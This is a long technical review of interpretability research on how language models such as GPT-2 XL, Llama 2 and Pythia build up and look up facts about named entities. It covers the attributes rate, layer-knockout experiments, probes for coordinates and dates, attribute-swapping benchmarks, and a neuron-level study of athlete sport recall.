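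The tokens for the ice hockey player Mark Messier suggest that the model narrows its description in stages. At layer 25 of GPT-2 XL, the list includes "Jr", "Sr", "Clarence" and "Architects", which give little information about him. By layer 35 it includes "hockey", "NHL" and several team names. Messier played for the Rangers, the Canucks and the Oilers, but not for the Islanders or the Leafs, which are also on the list. A model could produce most of this list from only the fact that Messier was a famous NHL player.

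One test for this would be to score Messier's tokens against another hockey player's Wikipedia set. If the rate barely changed, then the rate mostly measures the type of entity. A comparison with random tokens or embeddings can't rule out that possibility.

Later work gives another reason not to treat the rate as a general measure of knowledge. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, adapted the rate to research topics such as "reinforcement learning" and tested whether it tracks a model's knowledge of a field. They trained copies of Llama 2 7B further on papers from different fields, then tested each copy on sentences about artificial intelligence with a missing technical term. Copies trained on closely related fields did better than those trained on unrelated ones, such as materials science. The attributes rate did not correlate with these results,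 and the same was true for GPT-2 XL.

These results don't count directly against enrichment, because Sharma and colleagues studied topics rather than named entities and calculated the rate only at the last layer. The vector there is used to predict the next word, and may no longer favour words related to the subject. They used only the last layer because rates from each layer are hard to compare across newer models such as Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, whose intermediate vectors may not suit direct projection.

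### Could the rise come from the projection itself?

Because vocabulary projection is less reliable in earlier layers, the attributes rate could rise even if the related words were present from the start. Geva and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rate is low for the embeddings and continues to increase in the last few layers, where projection is more accurate.

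Their reply is reasonable, but it relies on the two ends of the network, and subject enrichment is supposed to happen mostly between them. A vector at layer 8 could contain an attribute in a form that the output layer can't read until layer 25 has converted it. The attribute would then appear on the graph about 17 layers late. So the curve shows that the upper layers contain related words more reliably than it shows when the model added them.

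The knockout experiment is less exposed to this problem because the researchers removed early layers and read the vector much later, without projecting any early vectors. But removing the MLP layers would also have lowered the rate if they had only been converting attributes that were already present. The test shows that the final list depends on these layers, but not whether they look the attributes up or make them readable.

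### Removing ten layers or one

The knockout spans ten layers, which is a fifth of GPT-2 XL and more than a third of GPT-J, so some of the words may be lost just because the disruption is so large. The knockout also interferes with assembling the name, which was enough to lower recall of capitals in Kaplan and colleagues' test.

Removing a single block did far less damage. When Morand and colleagues removed blocks one at a time from Phi-2, only removals in the first layer changed the final vector much, as measured by cosine similarity to the original. They also compared the final vector with each block's output, and no layer stood out as the main contributor. They suggest that training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, may encourage models to build redundant paths.

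This result and the 88% loss could both hold in the same model, although they seem to conflict. If several MLP layers add overlapping information, the model can do without any one of them but not all of them. The experiments also use different measures. Cosine similarity compares the overall direction of two vectors, so it may hardly change when the model loses a single fact, such as the team an athlete played for. The attributes rate depends only on which words reach the top 50, so a small shift in the vector could push several of them off the list.

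The studies agree that the first layer is an important exception. Removing it changed the vector in Phi-2, and in GPT-2 XL the first layer brought a large gain in extraction. Removing a ten-layer block from the bottom of the network also removes the first layer, which may account for part of the loss. To separate these effects, researchers would need to remove blocks of one, two, five and ten layers in the same model, and check both the attributes rate and the model's answers each time.

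A newer study, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), offers a way to reconcile the two findings. It describes enrichment as a series of steps, several of which are necessary for recalling a given attribute, but most of the model's layers aren't needed. It also finds backup paths. On this account, knocking out ten layers does so much damage because it is likely to hit some of the necessary steps, along with many layers that the fact doesn't depend on. Calling all the early layers "the enrichment layers" would then be too broad for any particular fact.

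### Do newer models also rely on MLP layers?

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with up to 14 billion parameters. The DeepSeek models are Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 model. For each model, the researchers used 100 factual prompts that it answered correctly and examined the last token of the subject in three ways.

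The first experiments used causal tracing. In the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring the outputs of early MLP layers generally helped most. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models based on them, restoring early attention outputs also had a strong effect. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this effect was concentrated in the fourth layer.

In the second test, the researchers checked what the restored information has to pass through. They again restored a clean vector, but kept the attention or MLP outputs corrupted at the layers where the effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared.

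| Model | Attention kept corrupted | MLP kept corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, MLP layers matter far more than attention in all four models, including the two Qwen-based ones. Choe and colleagues doubt the result for attention because information can bypass a blocked attention layer.

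They therefore ran a third test, the closest equivalent of the attributes rate in these newer models. They set five consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero at the last subject token, collected the model's top 50 output tokens, and compared them with words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Unlike the attributes rate, which requires an exact match, their "objects rate" counts a token if a separate language model gives it a similarity of at least 0.7 to any word in the Wikipedia set. "Laptop" would match "computer" (0.71), but "cinema" would miss "movie" (0.68). This avoids penalising synonyms, but it also makes it even easier to match a word in a large set.

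In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the objects rate fell sharply when Choe and colleagues removed early MLP layers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, removing early attention layers also caused a sharp fall. They conclude that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to factual recall than MLP layers do and store a substantial part of the factual associations.

The evidence that early attention stores facts is weak. Early attention also gathers the tokens of the name, so removing it could stop the model from identifying the entity even if all the facts were in the MLP layers. To check for this, the researchers repeated causal tracing with 100 single-token subjects. Early attention still had a stronger effect in the Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL, so gathering tokens can't be the only reason for the difference. But they didn't make this check for the knockout,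 on which their conclusion mainly depends. The second test points clearly towards the MLP layers.

The results also varied within model families. LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the knockout test, while the smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B and the larger LLaMA-3.1-8B depended on early MLP layers. The DeepSeek model based on Qwen 14B depended on both, and the one based on Qwen 7B gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues compared the width of the MLP layers, the number and type of attention heads, and the size of the vocabulary, but none of these separated the models that depended on attention from those that depended on MLP layers. They suspect that several design choices interact with each other and with training.

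Neither the objects rate nor the last-layer rate that Sharma and colleagues used reproduces the original curve, in which related words accumulate at the name layer by layer. The evidence for the figure of nearly 50% therefore still comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Other parts of the account have support from more models. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) repeated the attention-blocking experiment in three multilingual models, XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5. In all three, information from the subject mattered most in the later layers, as in the English GPT models. However, information about the relation didn't always arrive first, since in EuroLLM and mT5 it peaked in the early layers and again in the later ones.

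*Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching, to find the parts of a model that matter for recalling facts. In every language model tested, these included early MLP and attention layers at the tokens of the entity's name. The study also gave vision-language models a picture of the entity instead of its name. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the same early layers for pictures and names. LLaVA-style models, which connect an image encoder to an existing language model, did not use these layers for pictures, although the language models inside them used them for names. Early layers may therefore enrich an entity only when it reaches them in a form they can recognise.

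## What do trained probes and interventions find in the representation of a name?

The attributes rate counts related words, so it can't show whether the vector for "Paris" contains a particular fact, such as the city's country. To test for such facts, researchers train probes or swap parts of the vector between entities. These experiments can support three claims. The first is that an attribute is decodable, meaning a probe can read it from the vector. The second is that the attribute has its own subspace, a set of directions that researchers can change without changing the entity's other attributes. The third is that the model uses the attribute when it answers. A probe can succeed even if the second and third claims are false.

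### Training a probe on names

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's vectors contain the longitude of cities. They run each city's name through the model and save the vector at its last token after every layer. They then fit a separate probe for each layer and compare the probes' accuracy. For numbers such as longitudes, a common choice is ridge regression, which finds the weights W that minimise:

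‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A is the vector for one city, Y contains the true longitudes, and λ sets a penalty on large weights, which discourages overfitting.

The researcher has to measure a probe's accuracy on cities outside its training set, because a probe that has memorised its training labels can predict them without using what the model encodes about the cities. A vector in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 entries, so even a linear probe has enough weights to fit almost any labels for a few thousand cities, including wrong ones. A more flexible probe can memorise more.

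Random labels provide a further check on memorising, which Hewitt and Liang turned into a score in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019):

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

In tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than flexible ones of similar accuracy. For numerical targets, researchers can shuffle the true values among the entities as a control. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did this ten times for its geographic probes and measured how much lower the error was with the real values.

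Random labels are most useful when the same names appear in both the training and test sets, for example in different sentences. If every test name is new, a probe trained on random labels does no better than chance. Neither random labels nor new test names rule out shortcuts that also work for new names, such as inferring a place's region from a name that contains it.

### Coordinates and dates

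*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) trained ridge regression probes on the last token of each name in three Llama 2 models and six smaller Pythia models. The names included those of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. The main measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

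The probes' accuracy on held-out names rose smoothly through the first half of the layers, then levelled off. At 60% of the models' depth, R² for the coordinates of world places was 0.88 in Llama 2 7B and 0.91 in Llama 2 70B. For years of death, the figures were 0.79 and 0.84, and for places within New York City, many of them obscure, they were only 0.22 and 0.36. Probes with a hidden layer of 256 neurons did little better than linear ones.

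Asking for the location or date before giving the name made little or no difference. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy, as did writing the name in capitals, which probably interferes with detokenization.

About a quarter of the world places originally had names ending in a state or province, such as "Dallas County, Iowa", which revealed part of the location. Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe wouldn't use the vector at the state's name. But attention can still carry "Iowa" to the last token, so the vector there can reflect the county's location even if the model hasn't stored where the county is.

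A probe could also produce a convincing map from a model that represents only countries. If the vector shows that a place is in Japan, the probe can learn Japan's coordinates from its training data and predict them for every Japanese place. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. This error would be 0.5 by chance. In the largest model, it rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features, and accept that a hierarchy of regional categories could explain it too.

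They also looked for evidence that the model uses such features, and found individual neurons whose weights resemble the probes' directions. In Llama 2 7B, fixing one "time neuron" at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. The neuron therefore affects the dates the model predicts, but because they fixed it at every token of the prompt, the result doesn't show that the model uses date information stored at the name.

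### A map, or a list of countries?

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the probing on the same places and people with static word embeddings, which give each word a single vector based on the words that often appear near it. No network processes the name. For names of several words, he averaged the words' vectors. He also reproduced the Llama 2 7B results, including a layer-by-layer comparison that starts from the model's own token embeddings.

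| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe), averaged over the name | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, embedding of the last token | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2 7B, average of the name's token embeddings | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B, layer 24 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 |
| The true country or century only | 0.96 / 0.97 | 1.00 |

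The last row shows that a high score requires little knowledge of geography. Always guessing the average position of the places in the same country would do better than the probe on Llama 2. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every set of vectors he tested did worse than guessing the average.

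He also tested static vectors that each belong to one Wikipedia article, so they distinguish places and people with the same name. On the entities that have such vectors, the static vectors gave an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, while Llama 2 7B reached 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82. Llama 2's median error for places was 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the static vectors. The static vectors have one advantage in this comparison, because each is already matched to its entity, whereas Llama 2 has to identify the entity from its name.

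This is a strong objection to reading the probes as evidence of an internal map. It is a much weaker objection to subject enrichment, which doesn't require a map. Between the embeddings and layer 24, the model adds a lot of information about which country a place is in or which century a person lived in that averaging the name's embeddings doesn't supply. These are still attributes of the entity, even if the model learned them from which words occur together.

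### Asking the model to read its own vector

A probe needs training data for each attribute and can output only answers that appear in that data. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) instead used the model itself as the decoder. They took the vector at the last token of a name in an ordinary sentence and inserted it in place of the vector at "x" in a prompt such as "The largest city in x". They checked whether the model's continuation contained the right answer. Kaplan and colleagues used the same idea to make a model repeat a word.

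In GPT-J, this method did significantly better than a linear probe on six of twelve tasks and significantly worse on one. For a country's currency, its average accuracy across layers was 51%, compared with 18% for the probe. For a company's chief executive, the figures were 48% and 5%. For an athlete's sport, the probe averaged 54% and the method 46%, but the difference was not significant.

The comparison favored the model over the probe. Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted each vector at every layer and counted a success if the answer appeared within 20 tokens on any attempt, while the probe had only one guess. Half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which is very little data for training a probe. The probe also had almost no chance of naming a company's chief executive, because few companies share one, so the right name would rarely appear among its training labels.

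As with causal tracing, later layers can add facts after the researchers insert the vector, so a vector that only identified Japan could still lead to the answer "yen". Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of the later layers.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much this matters. On six of the factual tasks, they compared the method with giving the model the original text and the question. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, average accuracy was 64% with the original text and 38% with the inserted vector. In Ministral 8B, it was 68% and 27%. They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from a single vector. On half of the tasks, answers based on this imperfect reconstruction were as accurate as answers from the inserted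 vector. In another test, the model that read the vector had stored facts that the model under study lacked, and it often used its own stored facts to answer. The method is therefore better evidence that a vector identifies an entity than that the vector already contains the entity's attributes.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues studied how a model's identification of an entity develops across layers. Using Vicuna 13B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, they inserted vectors for "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a prompt that asks for a short description. With vectors from the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. With layer 5 it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and with layer 6 it described Diana herself. Across 400 entities, the descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over about the first five layers. The model's descriptions were much less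 accurate for obscure entities.

### When do different mentions lead to the same entity?

Names and entities don't match one to one. "Georgia" can be a country or a US state, while "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" refer to the same team. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) examined whether the vectors for mentions of one entity form a cluster separate from those of other entities in five models, including Llama 2 7B. They measured this with an F1 score that is high only if the vectors for an entity's mentions lie close together and few other vectors lie among them.

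In that model, the score for ambiguous names, summarised over levels of difficulty, rose from 0.38 at the embeddings to 0.87 at layer 8. By that layer, the representations of the two Georgias were clearly separate. For entities with several names, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.81, then fell in later layers. Entities with very different names remained difficult, and the group that includes the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, averaged only about 0.5.

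These results depend on context as well as the name. Sakata and colleagues gave the model each sentence twice and took the vector from the name in the second copy, so the model could also use the words that follow the name in the sentence.

They report that 20 dimensions are enough to separate the entities. Llama 2 7B scored 0.90 in 20 dimensions, 3% below its score with all 4,096. They chose these dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the groups. They generated their random control vectors in 20 dimensions without this step, so the control doesn't show how much the selection improved the score. A linear probe also reached about 0.9, with the best results around layers 6 to 8.

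To test whether the model can use this identity information, they inserted vectors into a prompt that asks Llama 2 13B to choose between two entities, such as San Diego and San Francisco. The model chose correctly about 74% of the time with vectors from early layers, compared with 50% for guessing. It did slightly better on entities with better-separated vectors, but the correlation was only 0.18. The clusters are therefore good evidence that the model distinguishes entities early, but there is weaker evidence that better-separated clusters help it answer. The clusters also don't show whether the vectors contain attributes such as a city's country.

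### Changing one attribute of a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of whether attributes have their own subspaces. The benchmark covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities, each with six attributes: country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. A method has to find the part of the vector at the city's last token that encodes one attribute. The researchers then replace that part with the corresponding part from another city's vector.

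For example, if they move Tokyo's continent into the vector for Paris, the model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia". It should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The benchmark measures both effects:

- Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute in which the answer changes to the other city's value.
- Iso is the share of prompts about other attributes in which the answer stays the same.
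- The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

This test distinguishes possibilities that causal tracing can't. If the swap only carried Tokyo's identity, later layers could look up all of Tokyo's attributes, and the model's answer about the city's language would change too. A high score is therefore evidence that the swapped attribute has a separate subspace and that the model uses it.

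Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on prompts that it normally answers correctly. On entities outside the training set, swapping the whole vector scored 40.5%. It could hardly exceed 50%, because it changes all the attributes together. Directions from a probe-based method scored 48.8%, and features from a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6%. Multi-task distributed alignment search scored highest, at 60.1%. It trains on swaps to find a subspace that, when swapped, changes the target attribute and leaves the others alone. The subspace used about 4% of the vector's dimensions. The method scored 65.6% on new prompts about entities from the training set.

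The model therefore has partly separate subspaces for attributes, but they are far from independent. Language and continent were separable, but country and language were not, nor were latitude and longitude, even with training designed to separate them. Some overlap makes sense, since a city's country largely determines its language. Latitude and longitude show more clearly that attributes a probe can read separately can't always be changed separately, because Gurnee and Tegmark could decode both from the same model with high accuracy.

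On *MIB*, a wider benchmark of interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) also found that distributed alignment search did best at locating variables, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons. Better methods might still find cleaner subspaces. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods in a later competition on the same benchmark. Linear subspaces may therefore score low partly because the model encodes some attributes non-linearly.

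In theory, a transformer can store each of a subject's attributes in a separate part of the subject's embedding. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, constructed a one-layer transformer that does this, with an MLP layer that selects the block matching the relation. For N subjects and R relations, the embedding needs 6R log N + 1 dimensions, so doubling the number of subjects adds a fixed number of dimensions for a given R. Small models trained on artificial facts learned a looser version, in which a subject's embedding is approximately a sum of its attribute vectors. When the researchers gave such a model suitable embeddings for new facts, its MLP layer could retrieve those facts without retraining. These models have one token per subject, so the attributes can be in the embedding from the start. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that in real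 models a similar structure may form in intermediate layers, particularly for names with several tokens.

The results for Llama 2 7B fit that suggestion. Split words are easiest to recover from layers 5 to 7, and entities are easiest to tell apart around layers 6 to 8. In *RAVEL*, the best method could change a city's country fairly reliably from layer 8 onward. The city's other attributes stayed the same only about half the time at layer 8, but about 80% of the time by layer 16. One explanation is that a swap at layer 8 still carries much of the other city's identity, and the model separates the country from the other attributes over the next eight layers. Accuracy for coordinates also stops rising around layer 16.

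## How do the MLP layers look up attributes from a name?

Attributes become readable at the last token of a name, and switching off early MLP layers there does a lot of damage. Neither result explains how these layers get from "Michael" and "Jordan" to basketball. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to work this out neuron by neuron. After six to seven months of full-time work, they reported that they had mostly failed to explain the lookup, though they had traced it to five MLP layers of one model and ruled out some simple explanations.

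A neuron is one unit of an MLP layer. It takes a weighted sum of the entries in the incoming vector and applies the layer's nonlinear function to get its activation. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

### From a full model to five layers

The Google DeepMind team studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model whose 32 layers are numbered from zero. Each prompt began with an example fact about Tiger Woods and golf, followed by an incomplete one such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The right answer was always baseball, basketball or American football. From a larger set of athletes, the researchers kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Some of these may be lucky guesses, because a random guess among three sports is right about a third of the time. They chose athletes because many people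 share first names and surnames, so a single token usually isn't enough to identify the sport.

They first looked for the components that push the output directly towards the right sport. They replaced each component's output at the end of the prompt with its output from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, and let the change affect only the direct path to the output layer. A few attention heads had a large effect, and these heads mostly attend to the last token of the name. The most important was head 20 in layer 16 (L16H20). It also writes to the name's own position, where several of the other important heads read its output.

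An attention head transforms whatever it reads with a fixed matrix, so the team could turn L16H20 into a linear readout without training a probe:

score(sport) = u(sport) · W · (x − x̄)

Here x is the vector at the last token of the name, x̄ is the average of x over the athletes, W is the head's matrix, and u(sport) is the output layer's vector for the word "baseball", "basketball" or "football". The sport with the highest score is the answer. When this readout replaced everything from layer 16 onwards, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. It fell partly because the readout always uses the last token of the name, while L16H20 sometimes attends to an earlier one.

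The same readout was already right for about 90% of athletes by layer 6, and improved little after layer 8. The researchers also gave the model only the athlete's name and replaced all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages. Accuracy was 94% if they kept the MLP layers up to layer 15, and 85% if they stopped at layer 6. Accuracy collapsed if they removed the attention output of layer 0 or layer 1. Attention therefore has to gather the tokens of the name in the first two layers, but contributes little to the lookup after that.

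For names of exactly two tokens, they could simplify the first two layers as well. Pythia runs attention and MLP layers in parallel, so MLP 0 (the MLP in layer 0) receives only the embedding of the current token and works as a second embedding table. With MLP 1 averaged out and the attention weights fixed, the vector that enters layer 2 is a plain sum:

x = F(first name) + L(surname) + b

F and L are two separate lookup tables with one entry per token, and b is a constant. Having two tables lets the later layers distinguish Duncan as a first name from Duncan as a surname. MLPs 2 to 6 then process this sum, and the readout gives the sport.

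| Version of the model | Names tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | All 1,500 | 100% (by selection) |
| Readout replaces layer 16 onwards | All 1,500 | 98% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2, readout after layer 15 | All 1,500 | 94% |
| The same, with the readout after layer 6 | All 1,500 | 85% |
| Sum of two embeddings, MLPs 2 to 6, readout | Two-token names | 86% |

The last row covers a different set of names, so it doesn't mean the final simplification improved the model. The team chose layer 6 partly for convenience. They could have stopped almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15. Accuracy rose fairly steadily over that range, but the gains became smaller after about layer 5. They think later MLP layers mostly amplify a sport that the model has already looked up.

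Averaging out MLP 1 lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points on the full set of names. This is surprising because Busigin and Pinter, who also studied Pythia models, found that the MLP in the same layer was important for rebuilding split words. But the two studies measure different things, and MLP 1 could help the model recognise what kind of name it is reading without determining the sport. *Fact Finding* contains a hint of this, because MLP 1 seemed to affect whether the later heads attend to the name as an athlete's at all.

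The simplified circuit fits the account that Geva and colleagues proposed. It also makes the enrichment step small enough to examine, since only five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons turn the sum of two name embeddings into a representation of a sport.

### Why adding the two names is not enough

The sum is a poor starting point, because the facts belong to the pair of names and not to either name alone. Suppose the readout for basketball were applied directly to it. A linear readout of a sum gives one number for the first name, another for the surname, and adds them. It follows that:

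score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

Both sides contain the same four numbers. If the two real players each score 1, the left side is 2, so the scores of the two swapped names must also add up to 2 and can't both be 0. Whatever threshold the model uses, if both players score above it, at least one of the swapped names does too.

A neuron can get round this with its nonlinear function. The simplest such function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. (Pythia uses GELU, a smoother version that behaves similarly.) Let m be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let j be 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. Then this neuron activates only when both are present:

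n = ReLU(m + j − 1)

For Michael Jordan the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan it is 0, and for Tim Duncan the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron therefore computes a logical AND of "Michael" and "Jordan". A second neuron can do the same for Tim Duncan, and both can write to the basketball direction. The table compares the two neurons with a linear score that gives each of the four names 0.5.

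| Name | Linear score | Michael Jordan neuron | Tim Duncan neuron | Both neurons added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This solution needs a neuron for every person. That would be wasteful, since Nanda and colleagues expect Pythia 2.8B to store more than 50,000 facts. But if both players share a neuron, it will also activate for a wrong name. Before its nonlinear function, the neuron is a linear readout of the summed names, so if it activates for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also activate for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan.

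The model also cannot avoid the problem by storing the facts in the embeddings, as the small models of Ravfogel and colleagues did, because "Michael" and "Jordan" each appear in many people's names. Pythia has to represent many people with a limited number of neurons and still distinguish each pair of names. The Google DeepMind researchers tested two hypotheses about how it does this.

### Can one layer of shared neurons do it?

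The first hypothesis, single-step detokenization, still involves AND neurons, but each one responds to several athletes. One neuron might respond to any name that combines Michael or Tim with Jordan or Duncan. It would also wrongly activate for Tim Jordan, and it would promote facts about both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan whenever it activates. But each athlete activates many neurons, and each of those neurons responds to a different group of athletes. If Michael Jordan activates 20 neurons, all 20 promote facts about him, while the facts about the other athletes differ from neuron to neuron and largely cancel out. Tim Jordan would activate only a few of these neurons.

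Under this hypothesis, every neuron reads the name tokens directly and writes the finished facts, so one MLP layer would be enough in principle. The experiments contradicted all three of this hypothesis's predictions.

First, the five MLP layers shouldn't need one another's outputs. To test this, the researchers took each pair of layers and replaced the earlier layer's output with its average, but only in the input to the later layer, so the earlier layer's contribution to the sport readout stayed intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut paths that start at MLP 2. This result isn't decisive on its own. For example, if MLP 2 always doubled the surname's embedding, later layers might rely on the doubled version without any real intermediate step.

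The second prediction is that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person, since recognising "Michael" plus "Jordan" is the same operation whatever the fact. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model knew:

- his sport, his league and his team
- the state where he went to college
- the years of his NBA draft and of an Olympic appearance
- his shirt number
- the film *Space Jam*
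- his ownership of the Charlotte Hornets

They replaced each neuron's activation in MLPs 2 to 6, one neuron at a time, with its average over all the athletes, and measured how much the probability of each correct answer changed. The effects were hardly correlated for almost every pair of facts. The exception was the pair of years, 1984 and 1992, whose effects were moderately correlated.

This test is the most informative of the three about subject enrichment in general. It suggests that the model doesn't retrieve everything it knows about Jordan as a single unit, even if all of it ends up at the same token. But the test covers only one famous person, and other neurons may compensate when one is missing, which would distort the measured effects.

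The third prediction is that the neurons that write the sport should compute the AND themselves. To check this, the researchers defined a quantity called the non-linear excess. For a neuron and the name Michael Jordan, it is:

excess = a(Michael Jordan) − a(Michael + other surnames) − a(other first names + Jordan) + a(other names)

Each a is the neuron's average activation for that group of names. They calculated the averages from all combinations of about 100 first names and 100 surnames. If the neuron just adds up separate responses to the two tokens, the excess is 0. A perfect AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while a neuron that responds to either name gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A neuron with average activations of 3.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.4 for the four groups has an excess of 3.0 − 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.2, so it responds to the full name more strongly than it would if it just added up its responses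 to the two tokens.

A neuron could also show an excess because an earlier layer had already computed the AND and the neuron passed it on. The researchers therefore measured how much the excess increased between the neuron's input sum and its output, which isolates what the neuron's own nonlinear function added. They weighted each increase by the neuron's direct effect on the sport through L16H20, added up the results for each athlete, and divided the sum by the total excess in the sport readout. If single-step detokenization were right, this ratio should be close to 100%, but the median was about 23%.

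For a typical athlete, then, more than three quarters of the AND reaches the readout in some other way, most likely through neurons that build on earlier layers. The exact figure depends on several debatable choices, such as which neurons to exclude, and the researchers are wary of an experiment that takes differences of differences. None of the other versions they tried brought the ratio near 1.

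The failure of this hypothesis tells us about Pythia, not about what an MLP layer can do. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a single MLP layer that looks up facts from the sum of two embeddings. Its nonlinear function is squaring. If a neuron responds to one embedding with p and to the other with q, its output is:

(p + q)² = p² + 2pq + q²

The middle term is nonzero only if the neuron responds to both, so it carries information about the pair. The weights in this construction come from a formula instead of training, although the study also finds that pretrained MLP layers behave similarly on its task. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) also construct layers that store facts. Both cite *Fact Finding*, in which Nanda and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer a trained layer.

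### Scrambling the name before looking it up

The second hypothesis, hash and lookup, is that the first few MLP layers apply something like a hash function to the summed name, and later layers map the result to the entity's attributes. A hash function turns an input into a code that looks random, so similar inputs get unrelated codes. The vectors for "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" start out similar because the names share a token, but after hashing they would be nearly at right angles.

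Hashing would solve the AND problem with few neurons. Suppose the four names from the earlier example now have the codes (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), with the real players first. A neuron with input weights (1, 1, 0, 0) activates for both players and for neither of the swapped names. One neuron can therefore represent "plays basketball" for many people, while another represents "plays for a team in Chicago" for a different group. This fits the result that different facts about Jordan depend on different neurons.

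The first stage does more than scramble the tokens, contrary to the strong form of the hypothesis, which says that this stage takes no account of which names are real or what their owners do. The researchers trained probes for the sport on 80% of the two-token names and tested them on the rest. If the strong form were true, the probes would do no better in the hashing layers than on the raw sum of the tokens, and accuracy would jump when the lookup began. Instead, accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. It started at about 50% on the raw sum, compared with 33% for guessing, because some name tokens are associated with one sport. Early MLP outputs also differ in size between known and unknown names, which pure scrambling can't explain.

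Another prediction did hold up. If a layer preserves the additive structure of the names, its outputs for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" have the same midpoint as its outputs for the swapped names, "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". The researchers measured the distance between the two midpoints and divided it by the distance they got with unrelated unknown names instead of the swapped ones. A score of 0 means that the layer keeps the additive structure intact, and 1 means that the midpoint for the swapped names is no closer to the real players' midpoint than the one for unrelated names is.

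Most MLP layers' outputs scored between 60% and 70%. In the residual stream, which also keeps the original sum, the score rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6. Any nonlinear layer breaks additive structure to some degree, so the team repeated the test with the layers' weights randomly shuffled. The score was then only 20% to 40%, which suggests that training made the layers better at separating names that share tokens.

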